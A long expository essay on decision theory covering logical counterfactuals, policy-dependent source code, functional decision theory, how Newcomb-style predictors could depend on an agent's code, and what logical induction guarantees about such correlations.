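| P(act \| obs) | P(H \| M) | Undefined | No |
| A(obs)=act | S('M')='H' | Depends on what S returns | Yes |
| obs□→act | M□→H | Depends on how the agent would respond | Yes |

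Demski applied the test to the first three forms. The last row follows from his 2017 definition of the operator. By his test, the operator has no advantage over S('M')='H', since both describe an unseen response that can be one way or the other.

Whether P(H | M) has a value here depends on how one defines conditional probability. The usual definition divides by P(M), which is zero, so it leaves P(H | M) undefined. In the same discussion, Demski said he preferred to treat conditional probability as basic, as Hájek does, and not as a ratio. P(H | M) could then have a value even when M is certainly false, but it would still be a degree of belief and not a claim about the agent that could be true or false.

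Taylor replied that the answer depends on what kind of observation "obs" is. If it is a logical fact, such as whether a distant digit of pi is even, Demski had a point, because supposing a different observation would mean supposing a logical falsehood. But if "obs" is sensory input, A(obs)=act is a logical fact about what a program returns. Taylor did not object to asking what a computer would do with a different input and was trying to avoid only logical counterfactuals. Demski accepted this.

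His concession is limited. Under Taylor's reply, we can safely ask what S returns on an input it never receives, because only the input changes and running S gives the answer. But an agent evaluating a policy it does not have must also suppose a different output on the same input. That is still a logical counterfactual, and the agent needs a substitute for it.

### A different program for each policy

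Taylor's substitute was *policy-dependent source code*. Source code is one way of implementing a policy, and the same code can't implement two different policies. So if the robot had taken Y on seeing that its code was A, its code would have been some other program, B, and it would have seen B instead. According to Taylor, the robot's original question contained a mistake, because the robot imagined changing its policy without accounting for the resulting change in the code it observed.

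On this view, what an agent sees can depend on its whole policy, including what it would do later. Taylor accepted that this gives up the usual assumption that observations depend only on earlier actions. Supposing that an agent takes some action also has implications for the past. If the robot's code is B, its programmers must have written B, and something must have led them to write it. Traced back far enough, the difference is something like different initial conditions or a different random event, and a world with that difference may be strange but is not contradictory.

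This also deals with the misleading proofs in the 5-and-10 problem. Such a proof relies on showing that program A takes the $5. An agent that accepts Taylor's view thinks that if it took the $10, it would not be running A, so the proof doesn't apply and the agent doesn't need the chicken rule. The outcome in Troll Bridge is less clear. Taylor thought it would depend on how the agent chooses the replacement program, since some methods, such as inserting special cases into the code, are "stupid" enough for a troll to punish.

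Many programs would take Y, so the agent has to choose one. A reader suggested keeping A unchanged except that it returns Y in this one situation. Taylor agreed that this was one way to do it, and conceded to another reader that the choice is not determined in general. Taylor thought the choice makes no difference in most decision problems.

Demski thought it could make a big difference. His example is a repeated version of the 5-and-10 problem, in which going left always pays 10 and going right pays 5. An agent that has learned this goes left. To evaluate going right, it has to imagine running a program that goes right despite everything it has learned. The most probable universe containing such a program may be very different from the agent's own. Perhaps the 5-and-10 problem is rare there, and going right usually pays 100. The agent would then go right for a reward that its own world doesn't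 offer.

He extended this to agents with built-in exceptions. Exception agent number N goes right if at least N turns have passed and it has gone right on no more than 1/N of them. Suppose the worlds containing such agents vary widely in their rewards, and one in ten is far better than the real world could be. Around N = 10, we should expect an exception agent that lives in one of these very good worlds. The real agent goes left until it has gone right on less than a tenth of its turns. At that point that exception agent would go right, and the real agent does the same, because going left would prove that it was not that agent. It can therefore never learn to go left more than 90% of the time. With these payoffs it would average at most 9.5 per turn, when it could easily get 10.

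Demski admitted that he was not being rigorous about how such an agent would reason, and Taylor had not given a full decision procedure that he could check. The story works only if the agent finds the lucky worlds probable enough to outweigh the ordinary ones, but nothing in Taylor's proposal rules that out.

In reply, Taylor asked what the agent should conclude if it supposes that it goes right. It could conclude that going right is best by its own utility function, that it is maximising something else, or that it isn't a maximiser at all. A logical counterfactual keeps the program fixed as a maximiser of that utility function, so it requires the first conclusion. Taylor found this the strangest of the three, since it is easy to imagine an agent with other goals and hard to imagine 5 being more than 10. Taylor granted that worlds with the other kinds of agent might also be strange in a way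 that causes trouble. The more exceptions an agent makes, the more evidence it has that it came from a process that produces agents with complicated goals. Taylor compared this to the smoking lesion and expected the theory to have a lot in common with evidential decision theory.

This made the idea more plausible to Demski, but he still expected it to fail on his problem. I think his objection still holds despite the reply, because Taylor showed that logical counterfactuals are odd too, and an agent can lose money by reasoning about possible worlds that are irrelevant to its own.

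They also disagreed about what the agent should know in advance. Demski pointed out that there is no reason to expect an agent that does not update on logical facts to have good beliefs about which programs produce which behaviour, because finding that out takes reasoning. Taylor intended the agent to update on logic but not on its observations. An agent that has analysed D and K completely but does not know which of them it runs is an example. Demski liked the idea because attempts to treat logical and empirical uncertainty alike had failed, but he also hated it because treating them so differently still felt wrong to him.

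Taylor later moved back toward nonrealism, after writing out the 5-and-10 problem in *linear logic*, a logic in which using a premise can use it up. For example, a dollar spent on a candy bar can't also buy a gumball. The agent has one "start" premise, which it can use to prove that it ends up with $5 or that it ends up with $10, but not both. It must act before it can use the fact that its program returns the same action, so it can't first prove what it will do and then draw absurd conclusions about the alternative. The agent could construct either proof, although only one will describe what happens. Demski was not sure what linear logic added, since the protection against misleading proofs seemed to be the same as in earlier proposals.

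### "I am the kind of agent who dances"

Schwarz reached a similar idea through philosophy. He proposes replacing the impossible supposition that Yudkowsky and Soares require with "I am the kind of agent who chooses A". Philosophers call such a proposition *centred* because it is about who one is, and can be true of one person and false of another in the same world. Schwarz offers it only as a simpler way of stating a theory he rejects.

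One of Schwarz's worries about the impossible version is that the agent's beliefs no longer obey the laws of probability. An agent that supposes S('M')='H' presumably stays certain of the basic axioms of arithmetic. If S in fact returns 'stay', those axioms imply that S('M')='H' is false, so the agent is certain of both the axioms and something they rule out. Schwarz points out that this matters to Yudkowsky and Soares, who want to justify their theory by adapting a theorem that assumes coherent probabilities.

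He also asks what else should stay fixed when we suppose that a decision theory gives a different answer to one problem than it actually does. Do its answers to other problems change too? If they do, an agent might choose an act because of its benefits in some unrelated situation. Choosing a whole policy removes part of this worry for S, since the agent specifies an output for every input, but it doesn't settle what happens to other programs.

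Schwarz's Procreation case shows that the two suppositions can lead to different choices. A person knows having children would make their life miserable, but would prefer a miserable life to not existing. They have reason to believe that their father faced the same choice and used the same decision theory. If the theory's output had been "don't", they would probably not exist, so under the theory they should have children. The supposition "I am the kind of agent who doesn't have children" is only about the person choosing, so it changes what they believe about their father only if they think the two are alike. A reader objected that the father cannot have faced the same problem, because his existence did not depend on his own choice in that way. Schwarz answered that the case requires only that the person has reason to believe he did.

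In the happy dance, "I am the kind of agent who dances on seeing money" is true in exactly the two worlds where M□→H is true. Of the candidates, this statement is the closest in meaning to Demski's operator. With either one, we still have to specify how likely the money is for each kind of agent.

Conditioning still fails if the agent has read and understood its own code, because the agent then knows which kind it is and the other kind has probability zero. It is in the same position as the ticket holder who has looked at the ticket. It has to suppose something it knows to be false. This supposition at least describes a possible state of affairs, but Schwarz adds that philosophers understand such suppositions fairly well only when they are about particular events at particular times. "I am the kind of agent who dances" is more general.

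### Checking the unseen response

Demski returned to primitive counterfactuals in *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* (Demski, 2021). He writes C(A|B) for "A would happen if B did", and his one firm axiom is that C(A|B) and B together imply A. The same rule applies to □→, but here B is typically an action and A its consequence. He compares the project to the invention of probability theory, whose axioms could be written down without first deciding which beliefs were correct. In the same way, one could treat counterfactuals as subjective and look only for the constraints that make them rational.

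Demski sees a resemblance to Taylor's nonrealism, but thinks Taylor combined this subjective view with a separate idea, that supposing an action is the same as adding it to what one knows. He thinks the second idea is probably wrong, because almost any version of it fails on Troll Bridge. Yet he also argues that an agent whose counterfactual expectations differ from its conditional ones will accept a set of bets that is sure to lose money. He proposes that the two kinds of expectation should agree in real situations, although the agent does not calculate one from the other.

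MIRI (2021) quoted Demski as feeling that the problem of counterfactuals had been "mostly settled" for about a year, and the same newsletter linked to Alex Mennen's critique of one of his core arguments. *My Current Take on Counterfactuals* does not support so strong a phrase. Demski had not yet constructed a theory that met his own requirements, and none of the essay's proposals was meant to handle updateless problems such as counterfactual mugging. The proposals therefore do not supply the probabilities that M□→H needs.

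Demski's axiom brings out one practical difference between the notations. If B is an action, the agent can detect a false belief in B□→A by taking B and seeing whether A follows. But Demski's rule on its own gives the agent no way to check M□→H, because the agent can't make the money appear. With Dai's notation, the agent can run S on the string 'M' whenever it likes and, given the linking assumption, learn from the result what it would do if the money appeared.

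The check creates a problem for an agent that is still choosing, because once the agent knows the output, it can no longer compare policies by conditioning. It has to compare them while S('M')='H' is still uncertain, and it must also judge then how much Omega's prediction would vary with an output it has not yet computed.

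## What could make a prediction depend on the agent's code?

How much the prediction would vary depends on how Omega makes it. She could run S, run another program that always gives the same output as S, study the text of S without running it, or ignore S and go by how agents with similar traits have behaved. Her prediction might be equally accurate with each method, but the agent would have a different reason for expecting it to match S('M'), and the best choice might differ too.

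### Running S

If Omega has a copy of S and runs it on 'M', her result is S('M'). The agent can be sure that her result matches its own output on 'M' without knowing what that output is, just as a reader can know that two copies of a novel end with the same word before opening either. It only has to believe that Omega has the right text, that her computer works, and that S uses no source of randomness. Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, points out that a predictor could do this to an artificial intelligence on a standard digital computer. If the AI's surroundings were also artificial, the predictor could run a duplicate on a faster machine and learn the AI's choice before it chose.

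The agent also has to know which input Omega uses. MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, describes an agent who must take one of two open boxes. The left box contains a bomb that will burn the agent to death, and the right box is empty but costs $100. A predictor, now long dead, ran a simulation of the agent and put the bomb in the left box if and only if the simulated agent took the right one. She makes one mistake in a trillion trillion predictions, and she left a note saying she expected the agent to go right. MacAskill argues that anyone who follows Yudkowsky and Soares has to take the left box and burn, and he finds this bizarre.

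A reader asked what the simulated agent had seen. The prediction depends on the present choice only if the simulated agent also saw a bomb on the left. If it saw no bomb there, the prediction depended only on how the agent responds to an empty box, so even an updateless agent who sees a bomb should pay the $100.

### One function on two machines

Now suppose Omega runs S′, a program that is written differently from S but returns the same output on every input. The outputs then match because of a mathematical fact about the two programs. This fact may be easy to prove, as when one program adds a column of numbers from the top and the other from the bottom. But no general method can decide equivalence for every pair of programs, so the agent may have to settle for testing both on many inputs.

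Yudkowsky and Soares designed functional decision theory for cases like these. Their agent chooses the output of its decision procedure that would lead to the best outcome, whereas a causal agent chooses the physical act that would. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. The calculators may have different designs, but if one displays 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too. When two physical systems compute the same function, the behaviour of both *subjunctively depends* on that function. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares (2020) apply this to suppositions as well, so supposing that one system gives a different result means supposing that every system computing the same function gives that result too.

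Ordinary cause and effect is a special case of subjunctive dependence. If a scribe in Paris copies down what a calculator displays, a different display would have led to a different note. But subjunctive dependence doesn't require a causal connection or even a shared history. A calculator built by aliens on the far side of the universe would also give 7336 for the same calculation. A coincidental similarity is not enough for subjunctive dependence, though. If the Paris calculator and one in Tokyo both happen to be pink, buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.

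To calculate with this idea, Yudkowsky and Soares use the kind of diagram that Soares and Fallenstein described, with a single node for the output of the agent's decision function. In Newcomb's problem, arrows lead from this node to both the agent's action and the prediction. One-boxing and two-boxing then have the same values as for an evidential agent, but the functional agent doesn't treat its action as evidence, so it can ignore other correlations. In the smoking lesion problem, for example, no arrow leads from the node to the lesion, so the agent smokes.

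Yudkowsky and Soares defend this difference by asking what a causal agent would commit to in advance. Before the prediction, it would commit to one-boxing, since that would cause the predictor to fill the box. It would have no reason to commit to not smoking, even before the cancer spread, because this would not improve its chances of survival.

The diagram shows that the prediction depends on the agent's function, but somebody has to find that out first. Yudkowsky and Soares give the agent the diagram. They describe working it out from observation and experiment as perhaps the largest open problem for their theory, and MacAskill thinks the theory is only a promissory note until someone solves it. Demski, in comments on a draft of MacAskill's essay, answered that causal decision theorists also need somebody to supply a diagram, and that theirs may not always be easier to learn. Suppose a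 robot repeatedly plays a game against an exact simulation of itself. Whenever it changes its move, it sees the copy's move change too. It might well conclude that it controls the copy long before it discovers that the two run on separate computers. Demski conceded that a robot could reach this conclusion by accident, with no sound principle behind it.

### Is there a fact about which function a machine computes?

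MacAskill also doubts that there is any fact for the diagram to represent. He gives the example of a foreign calculator that works like ours but shows a minus sign exactly when ours doesn't, so that for 6288 + 1048 it displays −7336. If the minus sign means the same there as here, the two calculators compute different functions, but if it means the opposite, they compute the same function in different notation. MacAskill thinks there are only two physical processes, and which function each one computes is a matter of interpretation. The same would be true of an agent and a simulation of it, so whether to take one box or two would depend on an arbitrary decision about how to read the predictor's symbols.

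A reader replied that the two functions need not be strictly the same, as long as their outputs correspond. If the simulation answers in French, "une boîte" corresponds to taking one box and "deux boîtes" to taking two, and the agent can compare the two pairs. This seems right, because anyone who knows what our calculator displays can work out what the foreign one displays, whatever its minus sign means. The interpreter also can't choose which of the simulation's outputs predicts one-boxing, because the predictor puts the million in the box after only one of them.

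But MacAskill has a harder version of the objection. If any mapping between physical states will do, a great many processes each compute many functions at once. Part of the US economy might match the agent's decision procedure under some elaborate mapping. Supposing a different output would then mean supposing a different economy, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to the choice. Demski agreed that a successful account has to exclude such matches, and called this one of the main obstacles to finding an account. He thinks he needs facts about which computation is running for other purposes too, because he believes that whether an organism is suffering depends on the computations in it.

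To use S('M')='H', the agent may need only the probability that the box is full if the statement is true and the probability that it is full if the statement is false. A contrived mapping to the economy wouldn't affect these probabilities, because nobody could construct the mapping without already knowing what the economy was doing. Demski similarly suggests that counterfactuals could be subjective, although he admits that the extra freedom is a drawback.

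### Reading the code without running it

Omega may never run S or anything equivalent to it. Suppose S deliberates for an hour, but its last line returns 'H' whenever the input mentions money. Omega can read that line and make her prediction in a second. Her own program might compute a very different function, such as one that maps the text of any program to a guess at its output. It is then less obvious that the same function is being computed in two places. Yudkowsky and Soares cover this case by allowing the predictor's representation of the agent to be a mental model or notes on scratch paper. They hold that the prediction and the action must logically agree, except where the predictor makes a mistake.

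Dai's answer concerns this case. Omega analyses S as part of her computation, so her output should be logically correlated with that of S. If her method is sound (it never reaches a false conclusion about a program), the agent has as good a reason to expect the two outputs to agree as it would if she ran S. If she relies on rules of thumb, the agent needs some idea of how often they work for programs like S.

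A sound method can fail to reach a conclusion and still leave the prediction correlated with what the agent does. In counterfactual mugging, Omega pays $10,000 only if she predicts that the agent would hand over $100 when asked. As an invented example, suppose her analysis succeeds for 30% of programs like S, whether they pay or refuse, and she assumes a refusal when it fails. She then predicts payment with probability 0.3 if S pays and never if S refuses, so paying is worth $1,550 and refusing $100. If she instead assumes payment when her analysis fails, the values are $5,050 and $3,600. Paying is better by $1,450 in both cases.

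Dai's answer gives the agent a reason to expect some correlation, but the figure of 30% has to come from somewhere else. The agent's estimate must also hold up under further thought, which makes Agent Simulates Predictor difficult.

### Predicting from traits

A predictor who knows nothing about S can still do better than chance. MacAskill suggests that she might know that Scots tend to take one box and the English two, or remember how the agent has behaved before. He thinks most ways of predicting a choice don't involve running or representing the agent's algorithm. In such cases, a functional decision theorist would treat the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though one-boxing in Newcomb's problem was supposed to motivate the theory.

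Several readers agreed that functional decision theorists should take both boxes in such cases, and saw nothing wrong with it. If Omega fills the box for every Scot, a Scot who takes both boxes gets $1,001,000, and one who leaves a box behind gets $1,000 less. One reader proposed asking whether the predictor relies on features that agents can control through their decision, and nationality is not one of them.

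Demski thought there might be a weak connection even here. Suppose that a tenth of Scots read the same fairy tale as children, and that it influences how they think about the boxes. When one of them imagines reaching a different conclusion, perhaps they should imagine the others reaching it too. Demski suspected that a 10% shift might not be enough to change the prediction. That depends on how Omega uses her data. If she goes by the majority and 70% of Scots take one box, moving a tenth of them makes no difference. But if she fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who take one box, the shift changes that probability by 0.1, which is worth $100,000 in expectation, while one-boxing costs $1,000.

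MacAskill also objects that there is no sharp line between a trait and a predictor. A lesion might determine directly whether the box contains money, or it might do so through a person who examines the lesion and fills the box accordingly. Somewhere among the many cases in between, a tiny physical change would make functional decision theorists switch from taking two boxes to taking one. Readers replied that any theory has switching points, just as a one-penny price change can make someone who picks the cheaper of two hotels switch to the other.

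The comparison is not quite fair, because the two hotels are about equally good at the point where the traveller switches. If dependence were all or nothing, one-boxing would go from being $1,000 worse to being $979,000 better. The reply works if dependence comes in degrees, or if the agent is unsure whether it exists. Let c be the agent's probability that the prediction depends on its decision function. One-boxing is then better by

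979,000c − 1,000(1 − c)

dollars. This rises smoothly with c and becomes positive when c is about 0.001. An agent that reasons this way should take one box even if it is 99% sure that the predictor is only looking at its nationality.

### A predictor someone could build

Neal, a statistician, blames 57 years of disagreement on people's failure to think about the problem in concrete terms. He describes a predictor that a rich and unscrupulous person could set up today. The predictor sorts people into categories by traits such as education, height and brain volume. She then takes a sample from each category, uses fake evidence to convince the people in it that they are playing the real game, and counts how many take one box.

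If she always predicted the more common choice in each category, her accuracy would usually differ between one-boxers and two-boxers. Neal wants it to be the same for both, so she makes some predictions at random. In one of his examples, 80% of people belong to a category in which 5% take one box, and the other 20% belong to a category in which 55% do. If she always predicts the more common choice, she correctly predicts 73.3% of one-boxers and 89.4% of two-boxers. If she instead predicts one-boxing for everyone in the smaller category and for a random 13.9% of the larger one, she correctly predicts 77.0% of one-boxers and 77.0% of two-boxers. An example with three categories gives 70.7% for both.

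These proportions are hypothetical, but evidential and causal agents disagree even if the predictor is barely better than chance, and real people are probably at least that predictable. In a 1992 experiment, the psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky told 40 people that a computer program had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. The program did not exist, but Shafir and Tversky found afterwards that a simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted the choices of 70% of the one-boxers and 71% of the two-boxers. Neal thinks these figures are likely too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people.

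A player who knows their own category, and how often the predictor expects one-boxing from it, can work out before choosing how likely the box is to be full. Their choice then gives them no further evidence about the box, so even an evidential agent takes both boxes. The conflict arises only when players don't know these things and their choice is evidence of what kind of person they are.

Neal argues that players should take both boxes anyway. Common causes connect the choice and the prediction, as in the smoking lesion problem. He imagines a town of Norwegian and Italian settlers in which the predictor is right 80% of the time. She might be using church membership lists, library records or bowling scores. A player who reaches for both boxes should expect the million to be missing. But Neal thinks that if the player knew every causal connection between their background and the predictor's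 data, it would be clear that they should take both boxes. Since this is true whatever the connections are, he concludes that a player who doesn't know them should also take both boxes.

He supports this with a game in which the predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. The predictor fills the box for every player if most of the population would take one box, and for no one otherwise. Each player's choice is evidence about what the majority would do, so an evidential agent takes one box. Yet players who take both boxes always leave with $1,000 more than those in the same population who take one.

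The philosopher Arif Ahmed, who defends evidential decision theory, has rejected arguments of this form. He thinks that learning the causal connections changes the problem, because the choice is no longer evidence about the box for a player who knows them. Assuming that this change makes no difference amounts to assuming that evidential decision theory is wrong. Neal's argument will therefore persuade people who already think that causes are what matter, but I see little in it that would persuade Ahmed.

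### A predictor that simulates the player

Neal thinks a predictor would have to simulate each player's thoughts in detail to reach an accuracy of, say, 99.99%. A choice can depend on whether a certain memory surfaces or a pencil lead breaks in the middle of a calculation, and no system of categories would capture such details. Quantum physics rules out a perfect copy of a person. Neal also suspects that some people's choices are so sensitive to detail that even a very good simulation would have a significant chance of choosing differently.

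Suppose that accurate simulation is possible all the same. Neal assumes a functionalist view of consciousness, on which a detailed enough simulation of a person is itself conscious. The simulated player would then have the same kind of experiences as the real one, so a player who is trying to decide can't tell which of the two they are. Neal gives each possibility a probability of one half:

| The player deciding is | Effect on the real player's winnings of taking one box instead of two |
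| --- | --- |
| The real player | −$1,000 |
| The simulated player | +$1,000,000 |

Taking one box is better by $499,500 on average. This calculation is causal because the simulated player's choice causes the predictor to fill the box, so causal decision theorists should take one box here, without needing to suppose any logical dependence. Neal finds that choosing at random can be best if the predictor instead runs several unreliable simulations.

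The argument requires the simulated player to care about the real player's winnings. A simulated player who expected to be switched off and cared only about itself would gain nothing by taking one box, so a causal agent with such values would take both. Neal thinks it would be bizarre not to care, given that the player might be the real one. The reader who asked about the bomb was less confident, and thought that humans plausibly do have such selfish values. In that reader's view, updateless decision theory cannot represent them, because its utilities depend on how the world goes and not on which person in it is "me".

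Neal's two predictors don't include the one Dai had in mind, which reads the agent's code. A person's choice may be too delicate to predict without a simulation, but a program can be as simple as one that returns 'H' on every input. Omega can predict that program perfectly by reading it, and the agent has no reason to wonder whether it exists only in her analysis. Neal would treat a simulation that wasn't conscious the same way as prediction by category, so he would presumably take both boxes against an Omega who only reads code. Dai's agent would take only one box, because it supposes that if S had returned a different output, she would have reached a different conclusion. They could disagree about this even if both were certain that Omega is always right.

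### Learning that other agents are similar

An agent might not need to be told how the predictor works. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that can learn from experience how its own behaviour relates to that of others. This agent predicts both its observations and its own actions, whereas a conventional agent predicts its observations but treats its actions as coming from outside the world it is predicting. Each of the agent's hypotheses is a *universe*, which describes how the agent and everything around it behave. The agent updates the probability of each universe as events occur, including its own actions.

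A small invented example shows how this can produce a correlation. Two players repeatedly play the earlier Prisoner's Dilemma, with 2 each for cooperating, 1 each for defecting, and 3 and 0 if only one defects. The agent considers two universes. In the "matching" universe, both players always make the same move, and in the "unrelated" universe, their moves are independent. In both universes, each player is equally likely to cooperate or defect. If the agent gives the matching universe probability s, it expects the other player to make the same move as itself with probability (1 + s)/2. Its options are therefore worth

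cooperating: 1 + s

defecting: 2 − s

and it should cooperate if s is above one half. Suppose that s starts at 0.1. The players are certain to make the same move in the matching universe and have an even chance of doing so in the unrelated one, so the odds of the matching universe double every time their moves agree. After four agreements, the odds have gone from 1:9 to 16:9, and s is 0.64. The agent now cooperates, although it has never seen the other player's code.

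This is evidential reasoning, and Meulemans and colleagues argue that it is rational for an agent that is part of the world it predicts. They call the underlying resemblances between agents *functional similarities*. They say these can arise because agents have a common origin, like organisms that share genes or AI systems built from the same base model, or because agents independently reach similar solutions to a similar task.

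What the agent learns depends on its prior. If s had started at zero, no number of agreements would have raised it. Meulemans and colleagues use a *Solomonoff prior*, which gives more probability to universes with shorter descriptions. A universe with two similar agents has a shorter description than one with two dissimilar agents, because most of the description of one agent can be reused for the other. They prove that under this prior, the agent's policy and its environment always have positive *mutual information*, so learning about one reduces uncertainty about the other. The agent thus expects some similarity before it observes anything. But the mutual information can be very small, and an agent facing Omega needs to know whether Omega's prediction in particular would vary enough with its choice.

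The prior must also give some probability to the universe the agent lives in, a condition called a *grain of truth*. This is hard to satisfy when the agent and other agents in the universe are predicting each other. Meulemans and colleagues satisfy it with reflective oracles, the hypothetical devices that can answer questions about programs that consult them. They show that the agents' predictions converge to the truth, and that the agents approach an equilibrium in which each does nearly as well as it can according to its own beliefs, including its beliefs about how similar the others are to it.

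None of this makes the agent updateless, so it would presumably still take both boxes when it could see the million, no matter how well it had learned that Omega's predictions match its actions.

### Writing the dependence into the model

*Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) tests an agent that has nothing to learn about the predictor. Infra-Bayesian agents are meant for situations in which some uncertainties can't be given sensible probabilities. Such an agent keeps a set of admissible hypotheses, works out how badly each policy could do under any of them, and chooses the policy with the best worst case.

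In their version of Newcomb's problem, the transparent box holds $1 and the opaque box holds either $10 or nothing. The agent's policy is a probability p of taking one box. A predictor with accuracy α reads this policy and predicts one-boxing with probability

p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)

If α is 1, she predicts one-boxing with the same probability p as the agent takes one box. If α is 0.5, she is only guessing. The agent's expected winnings in dollars are then

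10 × [p(2α − 1) + (1 − α)] + (1 − p)

This increases with p when α is above 0.55, so the agent should always take one box. It decreases when α is below 0.55, so the agent should always take both. At exactly 0.55, every policy is worth $5.50. In simulations averaged over 1,000 episodes, the agent consistently chose the best policy.

The experiment shows that the agent calculates correctly once it has the right model. It provides no evidence about why a prediction would follow a policy, because Aryal and colleagues gave the agent the payoffs, the predictor's accuracy and the way her prediction responds to p. They write that the agent takes one box "for the correct reason", unlike an evidential agent, but they built that reason into the model. The worst-case rule doesn't explain the result either, since the agent has no uncertainty about how the game works.

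Aryal and colleagues therefore stipulate the correlation, while Meulemans and colleagues derive it from a preference for short descriptions and from what the agent observes. However, this derivation is for an agent that doesn't know which universe it lives in, and so doesn't know which program it runs. Dai's agent knows its own source code. Even if it also knew exactly which universe it was in, it would need another reason to believe that its output and Omega's are connected.

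## Does logical induction supply the correlation?

Dai guessed that a correct theory of logical uncertainty would supply that reason. By 2017 there was such a theory, logical induction, and in his comment on *The Happy Dance Problem* he asked whether it supplied the reason. It does for long series of similar cases, but the agent can use the correlation only until it works out the prediction.

### Prices for mathematical sentences

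Classical probability theory does not allow logical uncertainty, because it requires anything that follows from the axioms of arithmetic to be at least as probable as the axioms. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) replaces this requirement with a weaker one about betting.

Logical induction can be pictured as a market that sells shares in mathematical sentences. A share pays $1 if its sentence is true and nothing if it is false, and its price on day n is the reasoner's probability for the sentence on that day. A slow theorem prover publishes a growing list of theorems, which on day n might contain everything that Peano arithmetic (PA) can prove in at most n characters.

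A trader is a procedure that takes each day's prices as input and places orders. It is efficient if the time it takes to compute its orders for day n grows no faster than some polynomial in n, such as n². We value a trader's holdings in every possible world that the published theorems have not yet ruled out. The trader *exploits* the market if these values never fall below some fixed amount but have no upper limit. A logical inductor is a computable sequence of prices that no efficient trader exploits.

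Suppose the price of "1 + 1 = 2" stays at 50 cents forever, and the theorem prover outputs that sentence on day 10. A trader that buys one share a day has spent $5 by then. From that day on, every share it holds is worth $1, so it gains 50 cents a day without further risk. A logical inductor therefore can't keep that price. A trader can also profit without knowing which sentences are true. If PA proves "A or B" while A costs 20 cents and B costs 30 cents, ten shares of each cost $5 and will be worth at least $10.

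Garrabrant and colleagues show how to compute prices that no efficient trader can exploit. Each day, their algorithm combines a growing number of traders into one, with a limit on what each can lose, and then searches for prices at which the combined trader gains almost nothing. Such prices exist because the traders' orders must vary continuously with the prices. If a trader would buy at one price and sell at a higher one, it does neither at some price in between. The algorithm is much too slow to use in practice.

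### What the theorems promise about Omega

The most useful theorems are about long sequences of related sentences, so we need a sequence of Newcomb problems. In problem n, an agent Sₙ faces a predictor Oₙ. Their programs may take far longer than n days to run, as long as we can write them down quickly. Let Aₙ be the sentence "Sₙ takes one box" and Fₙ the sentence "Oₙ predicts one box". If Fₙ is true, box B is full.

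Suppose first that Oₙ is always right, and that PA can prove this in each case, if only by running both programs to the end. Then PA can refute every sentence of the form "Aₙ and not Fₙ". By the *provability induction* theorem, the price of the nth such sentence on day n approaches zero as n grows, even if the programs haven't finished running by then. If the price stayed high, a trader could keep selling those shares and profit each time a refutation arrived. Garrabrant and colleagues compare this to how the mathematician G. H. Hardy could come to trust Srinivasa Ramanujan's unproved claims after verifying enough of the earlier ones.

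This gives the agent the correlation it needs. Let a be the price of Aₙ, let ε be the price of "Aₙ and not Fₙ", and let ε′ be the price of "Fₙ and not Aₙ". Another of the theorems ensures that prices come to respect sums of this kind, so for large n, approximately,

P(full, if the agent takes one box) = 1 − ε/a

P(full, if the agent takes both) = ε′/(1 − a)

If a is 0.5 and both errors are 0.001, these probabilities are 0.998 and 0.002. One-boxing is then worth $998,000 and two-boxing is worth $3,000.

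This works even if Omega doesn't run S or share any code with it. Garrabrant and colleagues give the example of a helper program that returns an error only when a second program returns 0. The prices come to reflect this relationship, even if both programs are too slow to run. The case Dai had in mind, where Omega reads the text of S, is of the same kind.

The theorems also cover a fallible Omega. Suppose she is wrong 1% of the time and no efficient method can pick out the cases where she is more likely to be wrong. The probability the inductor assigns to "the prediction matches the action" then approaches 0.99. This doesn't establish a correlation, because if the agent takes one box in 99% of cases, an Omega who always predicts one-boxing will also be right 99% of the time. To tell her apart from an Omega whose predictions depend on the agent's choice, the agent needs to know what she predicts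 when it takes both boxes.

### Where the guarantees run out

Those cases may be very rare. The formulas above divide a small error by the probability of an action, so they are reliable only if that probability is much larger than the error. With an error ε of 0.001, the probability of a full box given one-boxing is 0.998 if the agent one-boxes half the time, but 0.5 if it one-boxes with probability 0.002. If the agent never one-boxes, the error and the probability of one-boxing both approach zero, and their ratio could be anything.

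Garrabrant and colleagues prove that conditioning a logical inductor on a sentence gives a logical inductor for the original axioms plus that sentence. But if the sentence is "S takes one box" and PA can refute it, the enlarged set of axioms is inconsistent and the theorem gives no useful guarantee. The published theorems eventually rule out every possible world, which leaves none in which a trader's gains could grow, so any prices satisfy the logical induction criterion. Garrabrant and colleagues also set a conditional probability to 1 if the condition has a price of zero. "If S takes one box, the box is full" and "if S takes one box, the box is empty" would then both be certain, just as they would be by the principle of explosion.

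The probabilities may still be sensible before the refutation arrives. In 1993, a mathematician could say that if Fermat's last theorem were false, certain unusual elliptic curves would exist. A year later the theorem had a proof, and anything follows from the falsehood of a proven theorem. Garrabrant and colleagues expect that an inductor would have had reasonable beliefs about what would follow while the question was open, but they have no theorem that guarantees it.

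An agent that occasionally explores at random to keep every action possible can learn the wrong lesson. Suppose the agent takes one box 99% of the time and explores by taking both the other 1%, and Omega can't tell when it is exploring. Omega expects one-boxing each time, so she always fills the box. The agent gets $1,001,000 whenever it explores, and learns that the box is full even if it takes both. That is true when it explores, but Omega would leave the box empty if the agent regularly took both.

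The theorems also guarantee nothing about any particular day. If you set all of a logical inductor's prices to zero on day 23, or on any finite number of days, it is still a logical inductor. So an agent that faces Omega only once may not have noticed the link by then, even if it uses a logical inductor.

It also can't work out how long it would have to wait. Garrabrant and colleagues prove that no program can compute, for every provable sentence, a day after which its price will stay close to 1. Such a program could be used to decide whether any given sentence is provable, and no program can decide that.

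### When the agent can compute the prediction

Thinking for as long as possible before choosing is a mistake in *Agent Simulates Predictor*, a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor has less computing time than the agent. The agent can run the predictor's whole calculation and find out what she predicted before it chooses. *Agents that can predict their Newcomb predictor* describes this as a problem in which more computing power seems to hurt the agent. It credits the problem to Gary Drescher and a formal model of it to Vladimir Slepnev.

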